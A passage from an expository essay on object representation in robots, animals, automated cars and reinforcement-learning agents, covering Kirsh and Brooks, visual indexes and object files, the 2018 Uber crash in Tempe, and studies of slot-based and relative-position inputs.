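The other example is stronger. Someone who hears that a friend has broken both legs expects to see the friend on crutches, and so can recognise them from a distance. The news has to change what the person expects of one individual they can't see. Kirsh argues that this requires something like a long-term memory indexed by object, in which new facts can alter old expectations. It is hard to see how a list of features or a map of filled space could do this, especially since the friend may turn up anywhere.

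Brooks complains that matching descriptions is slow. Kirsh replies that speakers choose among dozens of words in hundreds of milliseconds, so people can evidently use concepts quickly. This shows only that speed is no barrier in one well-practised activity. Kirsh concedes that argument cannot settle the issue without timings for a particular creature.

### Replies from robots

Brooks's group had its own answer, a robot called Herbert, built by Jonathan Connell. Herbert wandered through offices, picked up drink cans and carried them back to where it had started. It kept no internal state for longer than three seconds. To find its way back, it used one set of turning rules when its fingers were apart and another when they were closed on a can, so it did not need to remember that it had found one.

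Herbert's method works only while the can stays in its hand, although an observer might well have credited it with a map and a plan. If Herbert put the can down among others and then had to fetch the same one, it could not use its fingers to identify it. The task its designer gave it did not require this, since any can would do.

Another robot, Maja Matarić's Toto, did store a map. Each landmark had its own small circuit, which compared the robot's predictions with the landmark detector's output. Toto could head for a landmark it could not see. Brooks took this as proof that a robot can make predictions and plans without a central store of symbols. But walls and corridors don't move, so Toto could identify a landmark by its place in the map alone.

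Brooks (1997) took up the challenge in *From earwigs to humans*, whose title plays on Kirsh's. He acknowledged that the work so far had mostly emulated insects and involved little complex handling of objects. By then his group was building a humanoid robot and hoped to reach more human abilities through development and social interaction. This was a research plan, and it did not show how a robot would keep track of Kirsh's injured friend.

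In *The Implications of Embodiment for Behavior and Cognition*, Hoffmann and Pfeifer (2012) also try to build an account of cognition from simple interactions between body and surroundings. They suggest that an agent's first representations may concern its own body, including predictions of what its movements will do. Their account does not extend to planning, abstract reasoning or language.

### Representation-hungry problems

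In *Doing without representing?*, Clark and Toribio (1994) gave the most influential general account of where control without representations should fail. They call a problem "representation-hungry" if the agent has to deal with things that are absent, do not exist or would exist only if something else were true, or if it has to respond to a property whose physical signs have too little in common for a simple detector to pick them out. Being valuable is such a property, because coins, paintings and letters can all be valuable but don't share a shape or colour that a sensor could detect.

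The child behind the van meets the first condition. So does the cup with the coin, because an earlier event distinguishes it. The red square and the blue circle don't clearly meet either condition, since everything relevant is in view and the difficulty is in combining it. The conditions therefore cover hidden and identical things better than they cover binding.

Clark and Toribio also make the fair point that success at walking or avoiding walls is weak evidence that intelligence in general needs no representations, because those tasks don't need them.

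Opponents reply that a past event can change an agent, and so affect its later behaviour, without leaving anything that counts as a representation. A bent key no longer opens the door, but nobody would say it represents the accident that bent it. On this view, a task that involves something absent raises the same question as a simpler task, namely when an internal state counts as representing anything.

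The reply somewhat weakens the inference from absence to representation, but it doesn't reduce what the agent has to store. The driver's internal state, whatever one calls it, has to differ depending on whether the child went behind the van, and so does any state sufficient for the driver's task.

### Markers, indexes and files

Several proposals use something between a bare feature and a full object representation. Philip Agre and David Chapman developed one in Pengi, a program they described in 1987. Pengi played a video game in which a penguin moves among blocks of ice and tries to avoid bees, which it can kill by kicking blocks into them.

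Pengi used markers defined by role, such as "the bee that is chasing me now," instead of naming each bee and keeping a record of it. If one bee stopped chasing the penguin and another started, the marker applied to the new bee. This suits the game because the penguin has to escape from whichever bee is chasing it.

Such a marker picks out an object only while the object fills the role. "The block I am holding" picks out one block among a hundred identical ones while the agent holds it. Once the agent puts it down, the description no longer applies to anything, so the agent can't use it to find the same block again.

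The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn proposed the visual index, which stays with an object whatever the object's role. Like a finger resting on the object, the index lets the visual system keep track of it as it moves, without recording its colour, shape or kind.

Pylyshyn and Ron Storm tested the idea in 1988. They briefly marked up to five of ten identical objects as targets, and people then watched all ten move at random. The viewers had to distinguish a change in a target from a change in another object. Five targets can be chosen from ten objects in 252 ways, and nothing in the moving display showed which set was correct.

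The experimenters calculated how well people could do if they moved their attention from one target to the next and updated each position in turn. Even on generous assumptions about the speed of attention, they would get at most about 40 per cent right, but people actually got 87 per cent right. This is strong evidence that people can follow several things at once, although the calculation depends on estimates of how fast attention can move.

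In later experiments, people who could still pick out the targets were much worse at saying which target was which. Brian Scholl and Pylyshyn found in 1999 that people could keep tracking objects that passed behind a barrier, but did worse when objects shrank to nothing and then reappeared. The index can evidently survive a short absence if the object seems to have gone behind something.

It is less clear that people have a fixed number of indexes. George Alvarez and Steven Franconeri reported in 2007 that people could track up to eight objects if the objects moved slowly enough, but only one if the objects moved very fast. That fits better with a limited resource that people can spread over more or fewer objects.

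An index does not store properties. Daniel Kahneman, Anne Treisman and Brian Gibbs proposed in 1992 that the visual system opens a temporary "object file" for each thing and adds properties to it as they become available. In their example, a crowd identifies something in the sky as a bird, then a plane, then Superman, but sees it as the same thing throughout.

In their experiments, letters appeared briefly inside shapes and vanished. The empty shapes moved to new positions, and then a letter appeared in one of them. People named it slightly faster if it had appeared earlier in the same shape than in a different one. The letter had been on the screen in both cases, so familiarity with it can't explain the difference. Information about the letter seems to have travelled with the shape.

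| | Stays with the same thing | Stores its properties | Survives a gap in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-defined marker | Only while the role lasts | Only the role | Only if the role can continue unseen |
| Visual index | Yes | No | Briefly |
| Object file | Yes | Yes | Briefly |
| Memory of Kirsh's friend | Yes | Yes | For years |

Connell, who had built Herbert, later described a system that gives a robot something like an object file (*Teaching Perception*, 2019). The system starts with a bare label, such as obj-1, and the single fact that something is close. It looks for further properties only if its instructions call for them. In the example, someone has told the robot to identify nearby things and has also told it that orange, striped things are usually tigers. The robot checks the colour and attaches "orange" to the label, then checks for stripes and attaches "striped." It concludes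 that the thing is a tiger and runs away.

The robot needs the label first, because otherwise it would have nothing to attach the colour and the stripes to. It cannot record a full description. Connell points out that there is no limit to what one could find out about a single object, and that some tests, such as setting fire to it, would destroy it. The robot discards its records after a short while, so they would not help it recognise the same tiger the next day.

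### Memory in very simple agents

Researchers have also looked for the beginnings of such memory in agents small enough to analyse completely. Randall Beer used simulated evolution to produce an agent that catches falling circles and avoids falling diamonds. It moves only left and right, and has seven distance sensors and 14 artificial neurons.

Beer's 2003 analysis showed that the agent centres itself under the shape and then moves back and forth to scan it. It stays under circles and moves away from diamonds, but there is no single moment at which it recognises a circle. When Beer swapped one shape for the other early in the fall, the agent responded to the new shape, but after a late swap it carried on as if the old one were still there.

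Eduardo Izquierdo-Torres and Ezequiel Di Paolo showed in 2005 that controllers with no internal state could also tell shapes apart, so the task doesn't require memory inside the network. An agent's position depends on its earlier movements and affects what it senses next. As with Herbert's fingers, part of the memory can lie outside the controller.

Lars Marstaller, Arend Hintze and Christoph Adami proposed a way to measure the part inside. In *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* (2013), they define representation as the information that a network's internal states carry about the environment beyond what its sensors currently provide:

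R = I(E; M | S)

E is the state of the environment, M is the network's internal state, and S is the current sensor reading. Suppose a block is equally likely to drift left or right, and a single reading doesn't show which. A network that only copies its sensors has an R of zero. One that compares two readings and always stores the correct direction has an R of 1 bit. If the stored direction is correct 90 per cent of the time, R is 0.53 bits.

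Their networks evolved to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. R rose over the generations as the networks got better at the task, and during an agent's lifetime as it gathered information about a block. This is good evidence that selection for a task can produce internal states that stand for things the sensors don't currently show. But a high R doesn't imply an object representation. The agents dealt with one block at a time, so they never had to tell one from another, and facts such as "large" or "moving left" were enough.

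Dragonflies do something similar when chasing real prey. In *Internal models direct dragonfly interception steering* (2015), Matteo Mischiati and colleagues recorded the position and orientation of dragonflies' heads and bodies during the chase. A dragonfly's own turns would make the prey's image move across its eyes, as would the prey's steady motion. The dragonfly turned its head to cancel both effects, without the delay expected if it were reacting to what it saw. It reacted to what it saw mainly when the prey moved unexpectedly.

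The results are hard to explain with a controller that responds only to the current image, because the dragonfly appears to predict both the effect of its own movements and the motion of the prey. But it could do this with an estimate of the prey's direction and how fast that direction is changing, and nothing in the results implies that it stores what the prey looks like.

Dragonflies can also single out one target from several. Steven Wiederman and David O'Carroll reported in 2013 that when a dragonfly saw two small moving targets, a neuron in its brain often responded to one as if the other were absent. Later work found that the neuron becomes more sensitive just ahead of a target's last position, which would help it detect the target again after a brief disappearance. This kind of tracking is close to a visual index. If a second midge took over the first one's course during the gap, the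 dragonfly might well chase the wrong midge, but the mistake wouldn't matter because either one is food.

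## Automated driving with and without object lists

Mistaking one thing for another is more dangerous for an automated car than for a hungry dragonfly. The car may hurt its passengers by braking hard for a carrier bag, or kill someone by mistaking a person for something harmless. Engineers have tried cars that list the objects around them, cars that map only which space is filled, and cars in which one network turns images into a path without anyone specifying a list or a map.

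### What passes from the sensors to the wheels

With an object list, the software detects objects in data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and gives each one a class, such as vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist. A tracker links new detections to earlier ones and works out each object's position, heading and speed. A predictor uses these to estimate the objects' likely paths, and a planner chooses a path and speed for the car that avoid them. The planner does not receive the image, so if the list leaves out a child, it plans as if the child were not there.

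In *DeepDriving*, Chen, Seff and colleagues (2015) called this approach mediated perception and objected that it computes more than driving requires. The car only has to choose a direction and a speed, and most of the objects on the list affect neither.

An occupancy grid gives the planner a map of filled space instead. Hans Moravec and Alberto Elfes developed the method in the 1980s for robots with sonar. The software divides space into cells and stores the odds that something fills each one. When a reading arrives, it multiplies the odds by

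P(reading | filled) / P(reading | empty)

Suppose a cell starts at even odds of being filled, and a laser return is four times as likely if the cell is filled as if it is empty. One return raises the odds to 4 to 1. Three independent returns raise them to 64 to 1, a probability of 98 per cent. The planner then looks for a path through cells that are probably empty. A ladder lying in the road blocks the path even if the software has no class for ladders.

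A simple grid records only where things are now. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 3 metres in two seconds, so a planner that treats filled cells as fixed may steer into the space she is about to enter. Engineers can store a velocity for each cell and project the filled region forward. But the grid still doesn't record what fills the cells, so the planner can't take into account that a pedestrian, unlike a rolling barrel, may stop at the kerb.

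The third design trains one network to turn camera images into a steering angle or a path, usually by imitating human drivers. Dean Pomerleau built such a network in the late 1980s. The numbers that pass between its layers have no assigned meaning. Chen and colleagues point out that human drivers do different things in nearly identical scenes, which makes them hard to imitate. If half the drivers pass a slow car by steering 5 degrees left and half by steering 5 degrees right, a network trained to minimise squared error will steer straight at the car. Later networks can avoid this by outputting several paths with a probability for each.

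Companies have moved between these designs and combined them. In 2022, Tesla presented a network that estimated occupancy from camera images. Tesla said in its release notes for version 12 of its driving software, which reached customers in early 2024, that a single network trained on video had replaced more than 300,000 lines of code. Wayve, a London company founded in 2017, has based its approach on a single learned network from the start. In 2024, Waymo researchers described an experimental model called EMMA that could use camera images to plan a path, detect objects and map the road. Training it on all three tasks together improved its performance on each, but the researchers tested its paths against recorded drives, where a mistake doesn't affect what happens next.

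### Thirteen numbers for a motorway

Chen and colleagues proposed a compromise between listing everything in the scene and mapping the image directly to steering. Their network estimated 13 quantities from a single image: the car's angle to the road, its distances to nearby lane markings, and the distance to the car ahead in each lane. Some apply only when the car is within a lane and others only when it is straddling a marking. A short hand-written program used these estimates to drive the car.

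The steering command was

C × (angle − offset/road width)

where the offset is the car's distance from the centre of the lane and C is a constant that varies with driving conditions. To change lanes, the program measured the offset from the centre of the new lane instead. The car then turned towards it and straightened up without a stored sequence of movements, much like a driver following the single-point rule.

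When the program decided to slow down behind another car, it set the speed by

v = v_max(1 − e^(−c·dist/v_max − d))

where dist is the distance to the car ahead, and c and d are constants. For illustration, take a maximum speed of 20 metres per second, c = 1 per second and d = −0.25. The car would then aim for 17.9 metres per second at a distance of 50 metres and 12.6 at 25 metres, and would stop at 5 metres.

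"The car ahead in this lane" is a marker defined by role, like Pengi's "the bee that is chasing me now". If that car turns off and reveals another, the distance jumps, but nothing in the system records that the distance is now to a different car. This doesn't matter for following traffic, but it does after overtaking, because the camera faces forwards and the car just passed is no longer in view. The designers assumed that their car was always faster than the traffic, so the program started a timer and treated the lane as clear once enough time had passed. The timer replaced a memory of the overtaken car, and would fail if that car sped up.

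The researchers trained the network on 484,815 images from 12 hours of human driving in the racing game TORCS. It then drove on new tracks among other cars without colliding. It estimated distances reliably up to about 30 metres, beyond which a car was only a tiny spot in the image.

They also trained a network to map images directly to steering. It followed an empty road easily, but in traffic it drove erratically and often hit the car in front, even on the track it was trained on. The comparison is uneven, because the steering network for traffic learned from only about 80,000 images and received one number as feedback on each, whereas the other network received up to 13. The result suggests that telling a network which quantities matter helps when data are limited, but it doesn't show how a steering network would drive after training on six times as many images.

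For a test on real photographs, Chen and colleagues trained another network to estimate the positions of the nearest cars. Its average error was 6.30 metres, compared with 6.27 for a standard car detector that drew a box around each car and calculated its position from the box. The network was therefore almost as accurate without the boxes, although an error of 6 metres is large for either method. It also responded strongly to the parts of the image that contained nearby cars, so it had learned to pick out cars in order to measure the distance to them, even though its output was only a few numbers.

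### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 20 metres per second, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the software's record of the last seconds before the crash.

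The table summarises that record. The last column gives the constant deceleration that would have stopped the car before it reached her. It is calculated from the recorded speeds and the approximate distances they imply.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Deceleration needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | 1.8 m/s² |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | 2.0 m/s² |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | 2.5 m/s² |
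| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | 2.7 m/s² |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | 3 to 4 m/s² |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | 4 m/s² |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | 4 m/s² |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | About 7 m/s² |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Over 8 m/s² |

The software detected her early enough to stop gently. It kept tracking her until the crash, but each time it changed her class, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she would go. If it kept a class for long enough to build up a new history, it combined that history with a typical goal for the class. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane would travel along the lane. It assigned no goal to objects classed as "other", so it treated them as stationary.

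The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and it was not programmed to assume that pedestrians might cross away from a crosswalk. Even with the right classification, it could have predicted her crossing only from her observed motion, and only while that classification held.

Uber's software had an elaborate list of objects, but it lacked the continuity of an object file. An entry's history depended on its class, so the software lost the history when the object's classification was least certain.

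At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software recognised an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation requiring braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or changing the deceleration faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The software didn't alert the operator when the delay began. When it ended, the car still couldn't stop in time without exceeding those limits, so the software sounded an alarm and planned only a gradual slowdown. The car hit her at 17.4 metres per second (39 miles per hour).

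Even if the car had begun braking without the delay, 1.2 seconds before impact, it would still have hit her at roughly 14 metres per second, because Uber's limits let deceleration build up only slowly. The larger failure came earlier, when the software tracked her across the road for more than four seconds without predicting that she would keep crossing it.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber's safety culture. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated its braking system with 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement, assuming perfect sensors. The car avoided the collision in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The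 system would have begun braking 1.4 seconds before the original impact, often slowing the car enough for her to get across.

Volvo's system also detected and classified pedestrians, so its success in the simulation isn't evidence against object lists. Uber also kept its object list, but changed the software to retain an object's history when its class changed, allow for people crossing anywhere, and brake in an emergency without the delay. In Uber's simulation, the new version classified the woman correctly from 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This result is encouraging but weak evidence, because engineers had revised the software with this crash in mind.

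### What bearing and expansion might have signalled

The NTSB did not examine whether a rule based on bearing and expansion would have prevented the crash. The following inference from the geometry assumes that the woman walked in a straight line at a constant speed.

Based on the width of the road, she was about 9 metres to the left of the point of impact when the radar first detected her, so she was walking at roughly 1.6 metres per second. The car was approaching at 20 metres per second, and both would reach that point at the same time, so she stayed about 5 degrees to the left of the car as she got closer. If she had been standing still 9 metres to the side, the angle would have grown to 11 degrees by 2.6 seconds before impact and 18 degrees by 1.5 seconds.

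A rule to brake for anything with a steady bearing and a time to contact below 2.5 seconds would therefore have applied to her, however the system classified her. If the car had started braking then, it could have stopped a few metres short of her, even within Uber's limits.

Measuring these quantities would have been harder than the calculation suggests. The car was on a slight bend until about 3.9 seconds before impact, so the rule would have had to allow for the car's own turning. The forward cameras' recordings show the woman only for about the last two seconds. Radar and lidar, which work in the dark, had detected her well before that. They can provide time to contact as distance divided by closing speed, without an expanding image, but the software would still have had to link successive readings to the same moving patch.

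The crash also cannot show how often such a rule would brake for no reason. On a bend, a lamp post beyond the outside edge can lie straight ahead and get rapidly closer until the car turns away from it. A pedestrian walking briskly towards the kerb can also keep a steady bearing, then stop. The rule would have signalled danger in Tempe, but false alarms, which led Uber to suppress braking, would remain a problem.

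### Braking for a tin can

*Decision Making for Collision Avoidance Systems* (Jansson, Johansson and Gustafsson, 2002) describes a Volvo prototype that braked only when a collision had become unavoidable. It was meant to reduce the speed of every such crash and never to brake by mistake. These aims conflict, and the engineers gave priority to avoiding mistaken braking because drivers would not accept a car that braked without reason and the law required that the system itself cause no hazard.

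The prototype tracked each target's position, velocity and rate of turn, with an estimate of the uncertainty in each. It used these to calculate the probability that the target and the car would occupy the same space within about 1.5 seconds. The calculation didn't depend on what the target was.

In tests with an inflatable car, the prototype reduced impact speeds by 10 to 17 kilometres per hour. The team also drove it in real traffic with the brakes disconnected and recorded when it would have intervened. It made some mistakes, mainly at low speed with many objects nearby. Jansson and colleagues found no clear case in which it had tracked a real target for several readings and then misjudged the risk. The mistakes seemed to come from bad measurements, poor first estimates and false targets, such as a tin can, which can return a strong radar echo.

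To screen out such targets, they required the radar and a laser sensor to agree. Suppose each sensor detects 95 per cent of real obstacles and wrongly reports 1 per cent of harmless things, and their errors are independent. Requiring agreement reduces false reports to 0.01 per cent, but also reduces detection to about 90 per cent. The prototype showed the same trade-off, since the laser sometimes missed the inflatable car and the system then didn't brake.

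Another way to avoid false alarms is to ignore stationary things. Radar measures closing speed well, but many automotive radars have been poor at measuring height. If a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, a manhole cover, an overhead sign and a stopped lorry all approach it at that speed. A vehicle ahead travelling at 15 approaches at only 5, which identifies it as traffic. Designers can remove the manhole covers and signs by discarding any radar return whose closing speed matches the car's own speed, but this also removes the stopped lorry.

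Such a filter could also discard a crossing pedestrian. On the geometry above, the gap between the car and the woman in Tempe was closing only about 0.1 metres per second faster than if she had been stationary. Radar that relied on closing speed alone would have struggled to distinguish her from a signpost.

Knowing what a thing is helps because harmless things are common. Suppose a car passes 10,000 harmless returns for every real hazard, and its collision rule wrongly responds to one in 1,000 of them. It will brake for nothing ten times for every real hazard. If a classifier then rejects 95 per cent of the false alarms and 2 per cent of the real hazards, the car will brake for nothing only once for every two hazards, but it will ignore the real hazards that the classifier rejects. Jansson and colleagues concluded that correct decisions required accurate classification of targets, along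 with features such as width.

Better timing rules deal with a different kind of error, which Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2019) describe in *A forward collision avoidance algorithm based on driver braking behavior*. Time to collision can badly underestimate the danger if the car ahead brakes suddenly. Two cars both travelling at 20 metres per second, 5 metres apart, have an infinite time to collision. But the second car covers those 5 metres in a quarter of a second, so its driver could not react in time if the first car braked suddenly.

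They combined time to collision with this time gap and the distance that would remain after emergency braking. They derived their rules from 97 near-crashes in which people had braked hard. In simulation, the combination struck a promising balance between preventing crashes and avoiding interference with normal driving. All three measures are relational variables, and none depends on the kind of object ahead. But every near-crash in the sample involved a real vehicle, so the results don't show how the rules would work with a tin can ahead.

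### Giving the network depth and labels

Controlled experiments can test whether a learned driver benefits from information that engineers usually supply by hand. In *Does Computer Vision Matter for Action?*, Zhou, Krähenbühl and Koltun (2019) trained networks to steer in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Some networks received only the image, while others also received maps of depth, optic flow, surface colour and segmentation, which labels each pixel by kind and marks the boundaries between separate things.

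All the networks were trained to imitate the game's autopilot, using about 3.5 hours of driving. On the training roads, success rates were close to perfect with or without the extra maps. On new roads, supplying all the maps roughly doubled the success rate. The image-only network still had a lower success rate when trained on ten times as much data.

The game supplied the maps directly, so part of the advantage might have come from information that the image didn't contain. Zhou and colleagues checked this by having a small network estimate the maps from the images, and these imperfect maps still helped. A network with the same structure that hadn't been trained to produce maps did worse on new roads, so the benefit came from the training and not just from having a larger network. It seems that a network trained only to steer can rely on details specific to the roads it has seen, and that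 learning about depth and surfaces discourages this.

Depth and segmentation helped most, while optic flow helped less. The weaker result for optic flow is not good evidence against control by expansion, because the networks only steered while a separate controller kept the car at a constant 25 miles per hour. They never had to brake, and the rate of expansion should be most useful for timing that. The networks also acted on the current input with no memory of earlier decisions. The experiment therefore supports giving a driving network explicit maps of the scene, but it didn't test whether keeping track of particular cars helps.

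### Lists, grids and learned slots

Hamdan and Güney (2024), in *CarFormer*, came closer to testing that. They gave the same kind of network three descriptions of traffic in CARLA, a driving simulator. The first compressed an overhead map of the whole scene into a grid of codes. The second listed each vehicle's exact position, size, heading and speed. The third used slots, sets of numbers that a separate network had learned to fill, ideally with one vehicle per slot.

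The slot network learns by reconstructing the map from its slots, each of which reproduces part of it. At every step, the slots start from their previous contents, which makes each slot more likely to keep representing the same vehicle. Training doesn't require the slots to store speed or heading, but the driving network could predict from them where vehicles would be next, so they must contain information about motion.

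In the simulator, the car's mistakes affect what happens next. Each drive's score depends on how much of the route the car completes, with deductions for collisions and other infractions. With slots, the car completed 93 per cent of each route on average and scored 74.9 out of 100. With the coded grid, it completed about 60 per cent. The grid's failure may be specific to this network, because an earlier system called Roach completed 88 per cent using a map of the whole scene. Slots also scored higher on average than exact vehicle attributes, and their scores varied less between runs.

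When Hamdan and Güney stopped training the network to predict the future contents of its slots, the score fell from 74.9 to 57.3, mostly because infractions increased. The network evidently had to learn how vehicles move as well as divide the scene into them.

With only seven slots, the score was 48.2, and many of the infractions involved motorbikes and bicycles. These cover so few pixels that leaving them out added little to the slot network's reconstruction error. Enlarging small vehicles on the map raised the score to 62.9. A network that learns objects by reconstructing a picture therefore favors large objects and can miss small ones that a car must avoid.

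The experimental setup made the slots' task much easier. Every map came directly from the simulator, so the system never had to find a vehicle in a camera image. Each vehicle also kept the same colour from frame to frame, which made vehicles easier to tell apart and follow. The result is therefore about how to describe traffic to a planner once another system has perceived it correctly.

Within that limit, slots might avoid the mistake made in Tempe. A slot tracks a vehicle without first classifying it, so no change of class can erase the vehicle's history. But the slots in the experiment contained only vehicles, and a system that used them on a real road would first have to perceive someone like the woman in Tempe, who was pushing a bicycle in the dark.

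## Learned agents given objects, relations or pixels

CarFormer's slots came from a network that learns to divide a scene into parts without labels. Researchers have also compared game-playing agents and robots trained on lists of objects, on relations between objects and on plain images. Most of these comparisons change more than one thing at a time, so working out what the objects themselves contributed takes some care.

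### How slots compete for an image

Many robots use a network that summarises the whole camera image as a single vector (a list of numbers). The vector may contain everything the robot needs, but the controller has to learn which numbers describe the cup and which describe the tablecloth. An object-centric encoder instead fills several slots, each with its own vector.

The most common method is slot attention, which Francesco Locatello and colleagues introduced in 2020. The encoder first describes each patch of the image by its features and gives each slot a random starting vector. It then repeats three steps over several rounds:

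1. It scores how well each slot matches each patch.
2. It turns the scores for each patch into shares, which add up to one across the slots.
3. It updates each slot towards the average of the patches, weighted by the slot's share of each.

The share of patch j that goes to slot i is

A_ij = exp(q_i·k_j/√D) / Σ_l exp(q_l·k_j/√D)

where the encoder computes q_i from the slot and k_j from the patch, and D is the length of these vectors. The sum runs over all the slots, so one slot can take more of a patch only if the others take less. Chapin, Dellandrea and Chen (2025), in *Is an object-centric representation beneficial for robotic manipulation?*, note that ordinary attention normalises over the patches instead. Several slots could then settle on the same conspicuous object.

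Suppose an image has two red patches and two blue ones, and there are two slots. One slot starts as 60 per cent red and 40 per cent blue, and the other is the reverse. If the score is five times the overlap between slot and patch, the slots score 3 and 2 on a red patch, so the redder slot gets 73 per cent of it. This makes that slot's new average redder, and its share rises to 91 per cent in the next round and 98 per cent in the one after. Slots start at random because identical slots would each keep half of every patch.

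As in CarFormer, the encoder learns by reconstructing the image, or its features, from the slots. In video, each slot starts from its previous contents. This makes a slot rather like an object file, but a slot can also hold the background, a robot's arm or half a cup, and slot attention does not guarantee that a slot will keep an object that goes out of view. *SegDAC* (Brown and Berseth, 2025) lists other drawbacks of most object-centric methods, including a fixed number of slots and the need for image reconstruction or extra training objectives.

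### Positions relative to the player

A network given a list of objects may still lack the relations it needs. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) tested this on 13 Atari games. Their agents used reinforcement learning, trying actions and adjusting the policy to earn more reward. Each type of agent trained five times from different random starts, for 40 million frames each time.

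The object-based agents received every object's type, position and velocity. In the absolute version, positions were screen coordinates. In the relative version, the researchers subtracted the position and velocity of one object, the anchor, which was usually the character the agent controlled. For example, in the game Asterix the hero collects things from several platforms. When the hero is at (90, 60) and a cauldron is at (95, 60), the hero should make the same move as when he is at (40, 100) and the cauldron is at (45, 100). The cauldron's relative position is (5, 0) both times.

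The researchers fed these lists to a plain network, which joins all the objects into one fixed-length list, and to a transformer, which processes each object as a separate item and passes information between them. A third agent received only pixels. The scores below are scaled so that random play is 0 and human level is 1.

| Agent | Input | Score | Loss in altered games | Loss when the picture shifts |
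|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image network | Pixels | 0.69 | 7% | 88% |
| Plain network | Absolute positions | 0.62 | 62% | 44% |
| Plain network | Relative positions | 0.77 | 7% | 5% |
| Transformer | Absolute positions | 0.54 | 30% | 50% |
| Transformer | Relative positions | 1.10 | 4% | About 1% |

The losses come from tests on ten of the games, altered in ways the agents had not seen in training. For instance, Pong had an invisible opponent and Breakout had gravity. The last column shows the results of shifting the whole picture across the screen. This shift does not affect the relative agents, because a shift b cancels when one position is subtracted from another: (p + b) − (a + b) = p − a.

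Both agents with absolute positions scored lower than the pixel agent, so a clean list of objects did not help by itself. The relative version adds no information and leaves out the character's position on the screen. It helps by giving the network a relation it would otherwise have to learn to calculate. Derstroff and colleagues suggest that a transformer benefits more than a plain network because it can use each object's relation to the anchor separately and then combine these relations.

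Relative positions look better in the overall figures than in the individual games. The relative transformer beat the absolute one in 11 of the 13 games, but the pixel agent averaged more than the relative transformer in eight, sometimes only narrowly. In Asterix, the relative transformer averaged 213,542 points and the pixel agent 2,800. In Ms. Pac-Man, the pixel agent led by 3,907 to 2,449. The overall scores and losses are interquartile means, which discard the top and bottom quarters of the results. The 4 per cent loss therefore does not show the relative transformer's near-total failure on a new level of Ms. Pac-Man, where its score fell to 214.

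The researchers changed the anchor in a simpler game called Tag. The agent steers a player around a square arena with two fixed landmarks and tries to catch a moving target among five distractors. The distractors look the same as the target apart from their colour, which the agent receives as a type label. The table gives the transformer's typical number of catches in 500 steps.

| Positions relative to | Catches |
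|---|---|
| The player | 22.4 |
| The target | 20.7 |
| A landmark | 1.4 |
| A distractor | 0.7 |
| Nothing (absolute positions) | 1.8 |

Shifting the whole scene doesn't change positions relative to a landmark or positions relative to the player, so this property can't explain the advantage of anchoring to the player. The player anchor also turns with the player. If the target is x′ ahead and y′ to the left, the sign of y′ is enough to choose which way to turn. With absolute positions, the network has to work this out from two pairs of coordinates and a heading. The player-anchored input comes close to supplying the angle in the single-point steering rule.

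The relative transformer also did far better at simulated table football, where the ball was the anchor. It conceded 73 of 50,000 goals against the absolute transformer and 330 of 50,000 against a plain network with absolute positions.

These results don't show that an agent can do without objects. Derstroff and colleagues read the Atari objects directly from the game's memory, so no object-based agent had to find them in an image. They also chose each anchor by hand. The velocities came from comparing an object's position in successive frames, which requires knowing that it is the same object. In Tag, only the type label distinguishes the target from the distractors, so an agent with perfect relative positions but no labels could not identify which object to chase. The study is strong evidence that relations between known objects are a better input than their coordinates, at least when the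 right anchor is obvious.

### The opponent's paddle

An agent can also learn to use the wrong relation. In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and the computer opponent's paddle normally follows the ball. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents whose decisions pass through human-readable concepts, such as the distance between two objects. Their Pong agent used the vertical distance between its own paddle and its opponent's instead of the ball's position. They suggest that the opponent's paddle was more reliable because the ball flickers on the screen.

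Agents that play Pong well can fail when the opponent stops following the ball. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, trained agents on ordinary Pong, then tested them against a "lazy" opponent that stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. An agent given a list of objects with their positions and sizes fell from the maximum score of 21 to the minimum of −21, losing every point. An agent given pixels fell from 21 to about −4.

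The object-list agent did almost as badly (−20.9) when the opponent was invisible. The missing list entry might explain that score, but it can't fully explain the agent's failures, because the agent also loses to the lazy opponent, which is still on the list.

In Derstroff and colleagues' version of the invisible-opponent test, the agents given absolute positions also collapsed, scoring −20 and −19. With relative positions, the transformer scored 14 and the plain network 18, about the same as in ordinary Pong. Relative inputs give the ball's position relative to the agent's own paddle, which may have made the right relation as easy to learn as the wrong one. Their pixel agent scored 17 with or without a visible opponent, so it can't have depended entirely on the opponent's paddle. It could still have been misled by a visible but motionless paddle, as Blüml and colleagues' pixel agent seems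 to have been.

A list of objects therefore doesn't prevent an agent from learning a shortcut. During training, the opponent's paddle and the ball both predict where the agent's paddle should go, and the agent gets no extra reward for relying on the ball. A designer can remove the opponent from the list, but must first notice the problem.

### Removing the background

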